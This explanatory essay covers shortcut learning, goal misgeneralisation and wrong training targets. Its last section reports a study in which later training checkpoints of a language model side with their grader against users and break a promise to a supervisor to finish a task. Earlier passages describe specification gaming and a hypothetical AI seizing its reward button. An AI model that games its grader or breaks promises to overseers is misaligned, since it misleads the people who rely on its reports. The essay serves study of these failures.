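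The experiments used generated data in which the intended feature was right 90% of the time, and varied how predictive and how available the shortcut was. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, the networks relied on it even when it was less predictive. Networks with more layers had a stronger bias towards the available feature.

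Purely linear models were nearly unbiased in these experiments, whereas the linear model in the gradient-descent example was strongly biased. The results differ because each feature in the experiments sometimes predicts the wrong label. The training data therefore include many cases where the features disagree, and a linear model can use these to learn how much weight to give each one. Hermann and colleagues also measured bias relative to the best possible classifier for the data. In the strawberry pictures, the features never disagree and every mixture of them with the right signs is equally accurate, so only the features' scale determines which mixture the model learns.

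One of their tests with pictures suggests why networks pick up colour so easily. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and the shade of each gave a clue to the label. The network relied more on the larger object, even when its shade was the less reliable clue. In a picture of a strawberry, the red covers a much larger area than the seeds do.

Backgrounds have the same advantage. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell types of bird apart in Waterbirds, a set of images in which the background often but not always matches the bird. The networks relied on the background more than its reliability justified. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

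### Wild animals and chest X-rays

The proxy is often a feature of the place where the pictures were taken. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. Each camera's background hardly changes between pictures, so a classifier can learn which animals go with which rocks and bushes. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken at those locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

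| | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping the pictures removes most of the background and roughly halves both error rates, which suggests that the surroundings caused many of the errors. But the error still more than doubles at new locations after cropping. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from place to place, so the study doesn't show that the background alone caused the difference. Researchers were still working on the problem in January 2026, when *WildIng* (2026) used these photographs and others from the Serengeti to test a model designed to handle changes of region.

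A medical study gives more direct evidence about the proxy. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. An X-ray's source was therefore a strong clue to the diagnosis, and a separate network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays.

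The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above one without, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospital systems it was trained on, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. A rule that ranked X-rays by hospital system alone would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

The combined score was high largely because the network could tell the hospitals apart. Within Mount Sinai alone, where the hospital system gives no clue, the network scored 0.805, and within the NIH it scored 0.733, so it wasn't much better at recognising pneumonia in familiar hospitals than in Indiana. The Indiana figure is also rather uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

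Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by varying the pneumonia rates at the two systems in the training data. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When one system had ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose on the combined test set but not in Indiana. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the problem. As with the ink marks around skin lesions, but unlike in the strawberry case, the proxy improved the score on the training distribution.

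### Where the tendency weakens

Whether a network favours colour, and how it ranks other features, depends on the network and its training data. Networks trained on Hermann and Lampinen's generated pictures favoured shape over texture, but several studies since 2018 had found the reverse in networks trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection behind the hummingbird classifier. As Hermann and colleagues recount, those networks classified mainly by texture, whereas people classify solid objects by shape. A network that relies on texture might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

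The preference for texture also depends on how much of it there is. Hermann and colleagues describe an experiment with pictures that gave one object the texture of another and filled the background with that same texture. The networks relied more on shape as the experimenters faded the background. Hermann and Lampinen mention that training on altered copies of the pictures can also reduce the texture bias. Madan (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that varied training data matter alongside the network's size and structure, because such data lead the network to represent objects in a way that stays the same when incidental features change.

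None of these experiments tested the large models of 2025 and 2026, which take in both pictures and text. The older networks were trained on between a few hundred examples and about a million pictures, so we can't assume that systems with much broader training share their preference for colour or texture.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such models see. The test has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four similar ones. More than half include a picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, they succeeded on about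 86% of the groups.

Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More reasoning did little to reduce these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model, could reason for longer, its score on the strict measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision.

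The test doesn't set colour against shape, so it can't show whether the old bias remains. Still, a model that identified objects by colour alone would struggle to score this well, because a model has to find the mugs before counting them. The error rates also overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong.

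A different kind of mistake in their results is the closest to the red ball example. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle when the question had changed the key condition. The familiar wording and answer presumably appeared together in most of the model's training text, much as red and strawberries did in the shop.

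## From a wrong label to a wrong goal

A classifier that has learned "red" instead of "strawberry" mislabels a picture of a red ball, but nothing happens to the ball unless somebody acts on the label. Suppose the trainers instead build a robot to fetch strawberries from around a room. If it has learned "red", its skills at moving and gripping still work, so it finds the ball, steers around the furniture, picks the ball up and brings it back.

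This robot is an agent, a system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a reward, a score used to strengthen or weaken its behaviour. Suppose the robot gets +1 for each strawberry it delivers and −1 for anything else. If the strawberries are the only red things in the training room, fetching red things earns the full reward.

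Now put the trained robot in a room with 10 strawberries and 30 red balls, where it picks red things at random. The average reward per delivery is

(10/40) × 1 + (30/40) × (−1) = −0.5.

Ten deliveries earn −5 on average. A robot with a broken gripper delivers nothing and scores 0, while a faster red-fetcher that makes twenty deliveries averages −10. Greater skill therefore lowers the score here, although it raised the score in training.

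### Lost skills and bad rewards

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. A trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its trainers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations and listed two conditions for the failure. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills instead of memorising a sequence of moves, and a proxy has to accompany the reward in training but not afterwards. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee the failure because, as with the classifier, the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias.

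*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal definition that requires the agent to be capable both in training and in the new setting. This excludes agents that have stopped working.

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that stops working when they change the contrast of the picture it receives. This is a loss of skill, which may need a different remedy from a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that scores the results. Better predictions should make clumsy failures rarer, but if the scoring is biased, they also let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong result.

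A badly written reward is a different problem. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over instead. This is known as specification gaming. It differs from the red-fetching robot's failure because the agent scores well on the reward it was given, while the robot scores badly on a correct one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems if its trainers specify the goal imperfectly and it then generalises badly.

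In practice it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022; not the Shah who studied simplicity bias), discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded this answer.

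In *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a blog post about the study, the researchers suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred the model to politely decline. If so, the model learned the wrong goal, and otherwise the reward was at fault. InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters would have disagreed with each other, so this case remains unclear.

### Alexander's strawberry-picking robot

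The robot that Scott Alexander imagined on Astral Codex Ten in 2022 learns two wrong features, and they cause trouble at different times.

At first the robot flails around in a strawberry patch, and its trainers reinforce it whenever strawberries end up in a metal bucket, until it becomes very good at this. But all the training takes place on a sunny day, when the bucket gleams, and the robot learns to use brightness as a proxy for the bucket. One evening, when a streetlight is the brightest thing around, the robot still picks strawberries but throws them at the streetlight.

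The trainers then work with the robot under many kinds of light, until it puts the strawberries in the bucket every time. One day a man with a big red nose wanders onto the field. The robot tears off his nose and pulls it into the bucket, so it now has the right destination but still picks the wrong object. Alexander doesn't name the feature responsible, but the story makes sense only if the robot was using "red", or something close to it, as a proxy for "strawberry".

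The varied lighting gave the robot counterexamples to "bright" but none to "red", so it repaired only one of the two mistakes. Alexander remarks that somebody with such a nose should have been in the training distribution, so that the trainers could have taught the robot to leave noses alone. He concludes that trainers can never be sure they have covered every way in which the environment can vary. (He goes on to imagine a cleverer robot that behaves well only while people are testing it.)

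The story is invented, so we can't use it to estimate how often real agents do this. But it shows why success at a long task is weak evidence about what an agent has learned. The robot has to identify an object, pick it and put it somewhere, and each step can depend on its own proxy.

### The coin, the cheese and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues looked for the same failure in simple video games. A program generates a new level each time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

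The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. It had learned something like "move right", which had always led to the coin.

The raw score can make this failure look like partial success. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent often runs into the coin without aiming for it. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving to the right, past the coin. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

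Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure.

In the second experiment, the agent was a mouse in a maze and the reward was a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then retrained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around that corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere, but they continued to rely on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training. The image networks that used a simple but slightly unreliable feature made a similar mistake.

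The third experiment is the closest to the strawberry example. In an early version, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, matching the colour and not the shape. In the published version, the agent trained with a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked its way. Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the trainers wanted. If they wanted lines, the agent learned the wrong goal, but nothing in its training distinguished that goal from the right one.

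In the last experiment, the proxy is collecting keys, which is a step towards the reward. The agent needs keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

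*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes this ambiguity more precise using a version of the game. It compares the true goal with a proxy goal that rewards collecting keys as well as chests. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to nearly the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent pursuing the proxy goal makes long detours for keys it can't use. The paper calls levels of the second kind "distinguishing". Such a level can show which goal an agent learned, just as a red ball can show which feature a classifier learned, but only if the agent gets far enough to make a choice.

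### A thousand agents and two colour channels

Closer study did not support the interpretation that the yellow-gem result shows agents prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first noticed a flaw in the original setup. The software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, and this made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time, so the agent often couldn't see the line to choose it.

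The researchers built a simpler maze in which both objects are always visible, which cut training from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes. They could then train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Since an agent sometimes crosses one object on its way to the other, they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it.

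The researchers began with 100 agents that had learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seed. Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. Each point of the picture has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. An agent can learn to detect the yellow line in either the red or the green channel:

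| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | line | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |
| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |

An agent that relies on the green channel sees only the gem when choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, so it seems to prefer colour. When choosing between a green line and a yellow gem, it sees both, and the line looks exactly like the one from training. The same agent now goes for the line and seems to prefer shape.

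Another test partly supports this explanation. On a black background, roughly half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green. If the explanation is right, the agents that preferred green should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and they tended to. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, an order that the channel explanation alone doesn't predict.

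The random seed matters more here than it did for the fifty image classifiers. The classifiers' scores on pixelated pictures differed by a few points, whereas two maze agents with the same training could end up with opposite preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. People who train a single very large model can't afford to repeat the training hundreds of times to check whether theirs is an outlier.

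The newest work finds a different tendency. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object with a certain colour and shape, then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, 100 times per pair. On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, but this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross mostly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

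The agents mostly chose consistently between unfamiliar objects, though nothing in training required them to. Brown and Young gave each object a score, so that the chance of choosing A over B depended only on the difference between the two scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties.

Brown and Young also trained some agents on a second object after the first. Preferences from the first stage often persisted, even for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for it became stronger and kept the agent from learning the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. This is much like gradient starvation, and it suggests that if a robot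 had already learned to fetch red cups, it might learn little about strawberries beyond their colour. Brown and Young used only one seed for each training sequence, though, so some of the results for individual agents could be due to chance.

Together, these studies suggest that agents can keep their skills while their targets vary, and that small details of the training and the input can determine which target an agent learns. They don't support a general rule that agents go for colour.

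### Following the wrong guide

In the clearest example from Shah and colleagues' study, which arose unintentionally, an agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. During training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept incurring penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its observations included its past rewards, which it could have used to detect that something was wrong.

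When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent lost its skill, getting stuck near one spot and doing nothing coherent. This reduced its reward much less than skilfully following the anti-expert did. Doing nothing or acting randomly usually earned a reward of 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert earned a large negative one.

In two other examples, an agent's own actions can change the cases it meets, a difficulty the strawberry classifier doesn't have. In one game, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields for protection. The agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always around and shields were useful. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Destroying the monsters had put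 it out of distribution. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met monster-free periods and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

In the other game, the agent gets a reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent never stops learning, so there is no separate test. While it was clumsy, every improvement in chopping increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to leave enough standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every one. Continued learning can therefore correct a wrong goal only if the agent can still earn rewards after its mistake.

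Goal misgeneralisation doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values before answering. It also handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering.

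A reader commented on the researchers' blog post that these are failures of capability, because the surroundings change suddenly and the agent has no means of adapting. Shah and colleagues' definition partly answers this objection, since it counts a case only if the agent could do the intended task well after a little extra training. Gopher, for example, can obviously add 6 and 2. But they call their definition of "capable" provisional, and it is less clear whether the agent in the forest meets it, because that agent had never learned to chop sustainably.

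Shah and colleagues designed many of these examples to produce the problem, and they acknowledge that this makes the examples poor evidence of how common it is. The anti-expert case is an exception, because it came out of earlier work on how agents learn from one another (DeepMind, 2022).

### A goal or only a habit

The mouse might want to reach the corner, or it might only have a collection of habits that usually take it there. The experiments above mostly can't distinguish between the two. Shah and colleagues avoid the issue by defining a goal through behaviour. If an agent performs a task well, its behaviour is consistent with having that task as its goal, whether or not anything inside the agent represents it.

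Langosco and colleagues try to make the distinction measurable by asking which of two hypotheses makes an observed path more probable. One is that the path belongs to an "agent" heading for some square on a grid, and the other is that it belongs to a "device" that reacts in a fixed way to the kind of square in front of it. For a path that leads reliably to the place where the target used to be, the negative log-probabilities are 14.1 for the agent and 30 for the device, so the agent hypothesis makes the path about e^15.9, or 8 million, times as probable. For a policy that has memorised one route and wanders at random elsewhere, the figures are 72 for the agent and 69 for the device, which slightly favours the device.

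This separates a wrong goal from lost skill, as intended, but the researchers scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained agents. The result also depends on how simple a "device" has to be. A table of habits listing the right move for every grid position could reproduce any of the paths without having a goal.

The CoinRun agent shows that the word "goal" can be misleading even for a single system. Its network has two outputs, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's target, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right, which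 sounds more like a habit than a goal, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

There is better evidence that the mouse has a goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Predictions that used three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close.

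Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 at one layer of the network, whose activity tracks the position of the cheese. When they replaced this activity with activity recorded in another maze, the most likely next move changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place there, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They could also send the mouse to a new location by changing a single number out of 32,768. This didn't work for every location, and moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

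Edits like these would not affect a fixed habit such as "go up and right." The network represents a target and uses it to choose a path, which is much of what people mean by a goal. But it has at least two targets, and the surroundings influence which one it follows, so describing the mouse as having a single goal is too simple.

Agents can learn to plan without being built for it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They found representations of plans inside the agent, and changing these changed what it did. This is evidence against treating all such agents as collections of reflexes, although the Sokoban agent isn't an example of goal misgeneralisation.

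The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* doubts that training produces a network with a separate "slot" for a goal and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Its reason is that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling one from reusable modules. The mouse partly fits this picture, because its cheese-tracking is spread over many channels and only partly controllable. Yet editing those channels could redirect the mouse, so a network may not need a separate slot to have a target that can change while its skills stay the same.

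Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system has a goal. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and each description may fit everything it has done so far. They also imagine a mouse near a black hole. The mouse ends up in the hole whichever way it moves, so its behaviour is the same whether or not the hole is its goal.

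The second example is far-fetched, but the first applies directly to the maze agents. "It goes for yellow things" described them well until they encountered a green line. Then "it goes for things that show up in the green channel" described some of them better. Similarly, a robot that fetches a red ball could be seeking red things, round things or anything bright in the red channel, and seeing it fetch one ball isn't enough to tell which.

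## Human labels as a second wrong target

Suppose the trainers solve the colour problem by adding red balls, tomatoes and unripe strawberries to the training data, so that a system that relies on red scores badly. Each strawberry in the data still comes with a label that a person chose after looking at it, so the system could learn to predict that person's decisions instead of learning what a strawberry is.

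Yudkowsky works through this possibility in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, the Arbital page about an AI that has to get a strawberry onto a pedestal. One person puts objects on the pedestal, in front of the AI's webcam. A second person, the labeller, watches and presses a button whenever the object seems to be a strawberry. The AI learns from the button presses, and after training it can put objects on the pedestal itself.

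### From the farm to the button

Each press comes at the end of a causal chain. A strawberry grows on a farm, the first person carries it to the pedestal, and the labeller sees it, judges that it is a strawberry and presses the button. The trainers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but it has to work backwards from the press, and any link in between could explain it. The AI might learn "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make the labeller think of a strawberry" or "whatever gets the button pressed". The trainers are pointing at the strawberry, and the finger in the page's title is the labeller's judgement and the press.

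Suppose the training data now consist of 1,000 labelled objects. They include 200 red things that aren't strawberries and 100 unripe strawberries, and the labeller gets all of these right. They also include 10 plastic strawberries so realistic that the labeller labels them as strawberries. The other 690 are easy cases.

| Rule | Labels it matches |
|---|---|
| Red | 700 |
| Real strawberry | 990 |
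| What the labeller would call a strawberry | 1,000 |

The rule the trainers want comes second. It loses ten points for being right about the plastic strawberries when the labeller was wrong.

If 5% of labels are wrong at random, as assumed for the red balls, each of these ten labels multiplies the odds for the labeller rule over the real-strawberry rule by 19. Together they multiply the odds by 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion. A learner that started by favouring the real-strawberry rule by a trillion to one would end up favouring the labeller rule by about six to one.

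More data of the same kind makes this worse. Among 10,000 objects there would be about 100 accepted fakes, and 19¹⁰⁰ has 128 digits. A learner may start with a strong preference for the simpler rule, but that preference stays fixed while each accepted fake adds evidence against the rule.

A smarter learner is also more likely to end up with the labeller rule. A weak learner can't predict which fakes will fool the labeller, so it treats the ten wrong labels as noise and settles on "real strawberry" as the best rule. A learner that understands human eyesight and attention well enough to predict the mistakes can match the last 1% of the labels too. Yudkowsky points out that the problem might therefore not appear until late. An AI that understood only strawberries during development could come to understand the labeller's psychology once it is already very capable.

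A rule about the button can likewise fit the labels better than a rule about the labeller's judgment. In Yudkowsky's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Neither facts about strawberries nor the labeller's opinion of scarves can explain this press. A rule about the button can, because accidental presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor. If the scarf replaces one of the easy cases, the real-strawberry rule matches 989 of the 1,000 labels, the labeller rule matches 999, and only "whatever gets the button pressed" matches them all.

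This gives later links in the causal chain a general advantage. The shape of a strawberry affects the button through the labeller, so a full account of what presses the button already covers the shape, while an account of strawberries can't cover the banana peel.

A difference of ten labels in a thousand would be harmless for a classifier that keeps meeting the same mix of objects, but this AI can make its own. If a plastic strawberry is easier to make than a real one and labellers always call it a strawberry, an AI that follows the labeller rule with the least effort will supply plastic every time. An AI that follows the button rule doesn't need to make anything that looks like a strawberry. Yudkowsky imagines it building a small robot that grows legs, runs over to the button and presses it.

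### Why the labeller can't settle it

Showing the labeller a red ball resolved the doubt between "red" and "strawberry". The equivalent test here is to put a convincing plastic strawberry on the pedestal. The real-strawberry rule predicts no press, and the labeller rule predicts a press. The plastic strawberry fools the labeller, who presses the button, so the result supports the wrong rule.

If the AI instead presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, the result supports the button rule. Yudkowsky considers adding a third person who watches the scene and can overrule the label, but a capable enough AI could fool or bypass that person too. He suggests that the AI may have to describe the possible meanings in words and ask which one people intended, instead of trying them out.

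This argument applies only once the AI can fool the labeller. A labeller who cuts every fruit open will reject the plastic strawberries, and those ten labels will then agree with the real-strawberry rule. So the argument is strongest where the system is better at making fakes than people are at detecting them.

### Accuracy isn't the only pressure

The argument assumes that training selects the rule that predicts the labels best, but real training often doesn't. The networks in the simplicity-bias experiments lost five points of accuracy by relying on a simple feature, so a gain of one point may not be enough to make a network learn a model of human psychology. It could instead memorise the ten plastic strawberries as exceptions, or learn "looks like a strawberry from two metres away", which fits all 1,000 labels and doesn't involve the labeller. This last rule would still accept plastic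 strawberries, but it wouldn't lead an AI to go for the button.

Yudkowsky makes the claim about a system that seeks only predictive accuracy, in the limit of very high intelligence. He also considers ways to select for something other than accuracy, such as limiting complexity. Once the AI has learned "strawberry" well enough, its trainers could forbid the concept from becoming any more complicated.

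Another approach is to keep the AI's model of the labeller separate from its model of the object, and to define its goal only in terms of the object. The AI can still learn anything about the labeller. This seems the better approach because it doesn't reduce accuracy. An AI with both models can represent a plastic strawberry as "not a strawberry, but the labeller will think it is", and so predict all 1,000 labels. The numbers above show that a very accurate predictor needs a model of the labeller, but not that an AI has to adopt the labeller's approval as its goal.

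Yudkowsky worries that, under both ideas, the forbidden rule could return in another form. The AI's concept of the object might include properties so elaborate that they amount to a model of what fools a person, since this would fit the labels better. He still writes that the problem "doesn't seem impossible to navigate". He proposes testing it on a small scale, with a button that the AI can press and a simulated labeller who makes regular mistakes. New ways to influence the labeller would appear only after training, to imitate a system that gains new abilities.

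The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has a more specific proposal for picking out the right link. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains it with a simulated world of cells that switch on and off, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. Two sensors on the same diagonal each fire on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of time steps. In the example, this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often, because gliders fly from one sensor to the other. A new pair of signals counts as a glider only if it has the same explanation, so signals caused by tampering with the sensors wouldn't count.

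A strawberry's shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour usually appear together because a strawberry causes them all. A perfect fake would produce the same observations in a different way. But the usual explanation also covers how gliders normally arise, so the method may reject a real glider with an unusual origin. It might similarly reject a real strawberry grown in a laboratory. ARC hopes to avoid this by looking for the latest common cause of the two signals, but is "just not sure if it will work".

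### Making the judge the target

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) took nearly the opposite approach in comments on Arbital. His example is an AI that has to make a burrito without botulinum toxin in it. He feels "hopeless" about the AI extending the concept "burrito" to new cases in the intended way. The alternative is to define a burrito as whatever a burrito-identifier would accept, given enough time, where the identifier is a process that people can run. The identifier's verdict is then the intended target. The AI could still make mistakes about the verdict, but Christiano thinks people could largely leave it to the learning algorithm to prevent them.

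Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a tamper-proof judging machine that could recognise every poison, including those its builders had never heard of. Generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler to him than defining an ideal judge.

Christiano agreed that the judge would be hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful, but replied that it might be feasible if it only had to be modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. People would need to judge only about 1% of the burritos, so the judge could use 50 times the resources that went into making each one. Averaged over all the burritos, judging would then take 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, or half, of the resources used to make them. Christiano thought this second case was more likely but wasn't certain. He expected that some strategy would let the judge win, and called finding it the biggest open problem in his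 approach.

Under Christiano's definition, the ten plastic strawberries count as failures of the judge, which people can reduce by improving the judge. This is an easier problem to work on than the meaning of "strawberry", but it only helps while the judge is more capable than the AI. Spot checks also work better for training an AI than for catching its mistakes in use. Checking one burrito in a hundred may be enough to teach the AI, but if it still makes a poisoned one, that burrito will most likely be among the 99 that nobody checks.

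### Siding with the grader

Language models now provide some evidence on whether training makes a system aim at what its judge rewards. Much of their reinforcement learning uses a grader, an automated process that scores the model's answers in place of a human labeller. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "reward-seeking" to mean a model's tendency to represent its grader and act on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that does what they want for its own sake. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

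They did this by training each model a little further on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treat a false claim as fact. One copy of a model read that the grader rewards list comprehensions while users prefer for-loops, which are two ways of writing a repeated operation in the programming language Python. A second copy read the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader favours them) − (share of comprehensions when the grader favours loops).

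If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. With only one copy, an increase in comprehensions might come from having read so much about them. Both copies read about them, so the comparison largely removes this effect. Putting the claim in the prompt would have been simpler, but models often treat such claims as suspicious. In one trial, a model treated the stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

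The main subjects were checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's model o3 without safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports results on 14 coding evaluations, averaged over three matters of style. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, the gap changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

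A more serious test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Each figure below comes from about 300 trials.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
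|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so someone who saw only the 9% might conclude that training had improved it. The gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone, because the invented documents also affect the rates themselves. Both versions of the documents made the early checkpoint break its promise far less often than before, perhaps because they all discuss honesty.

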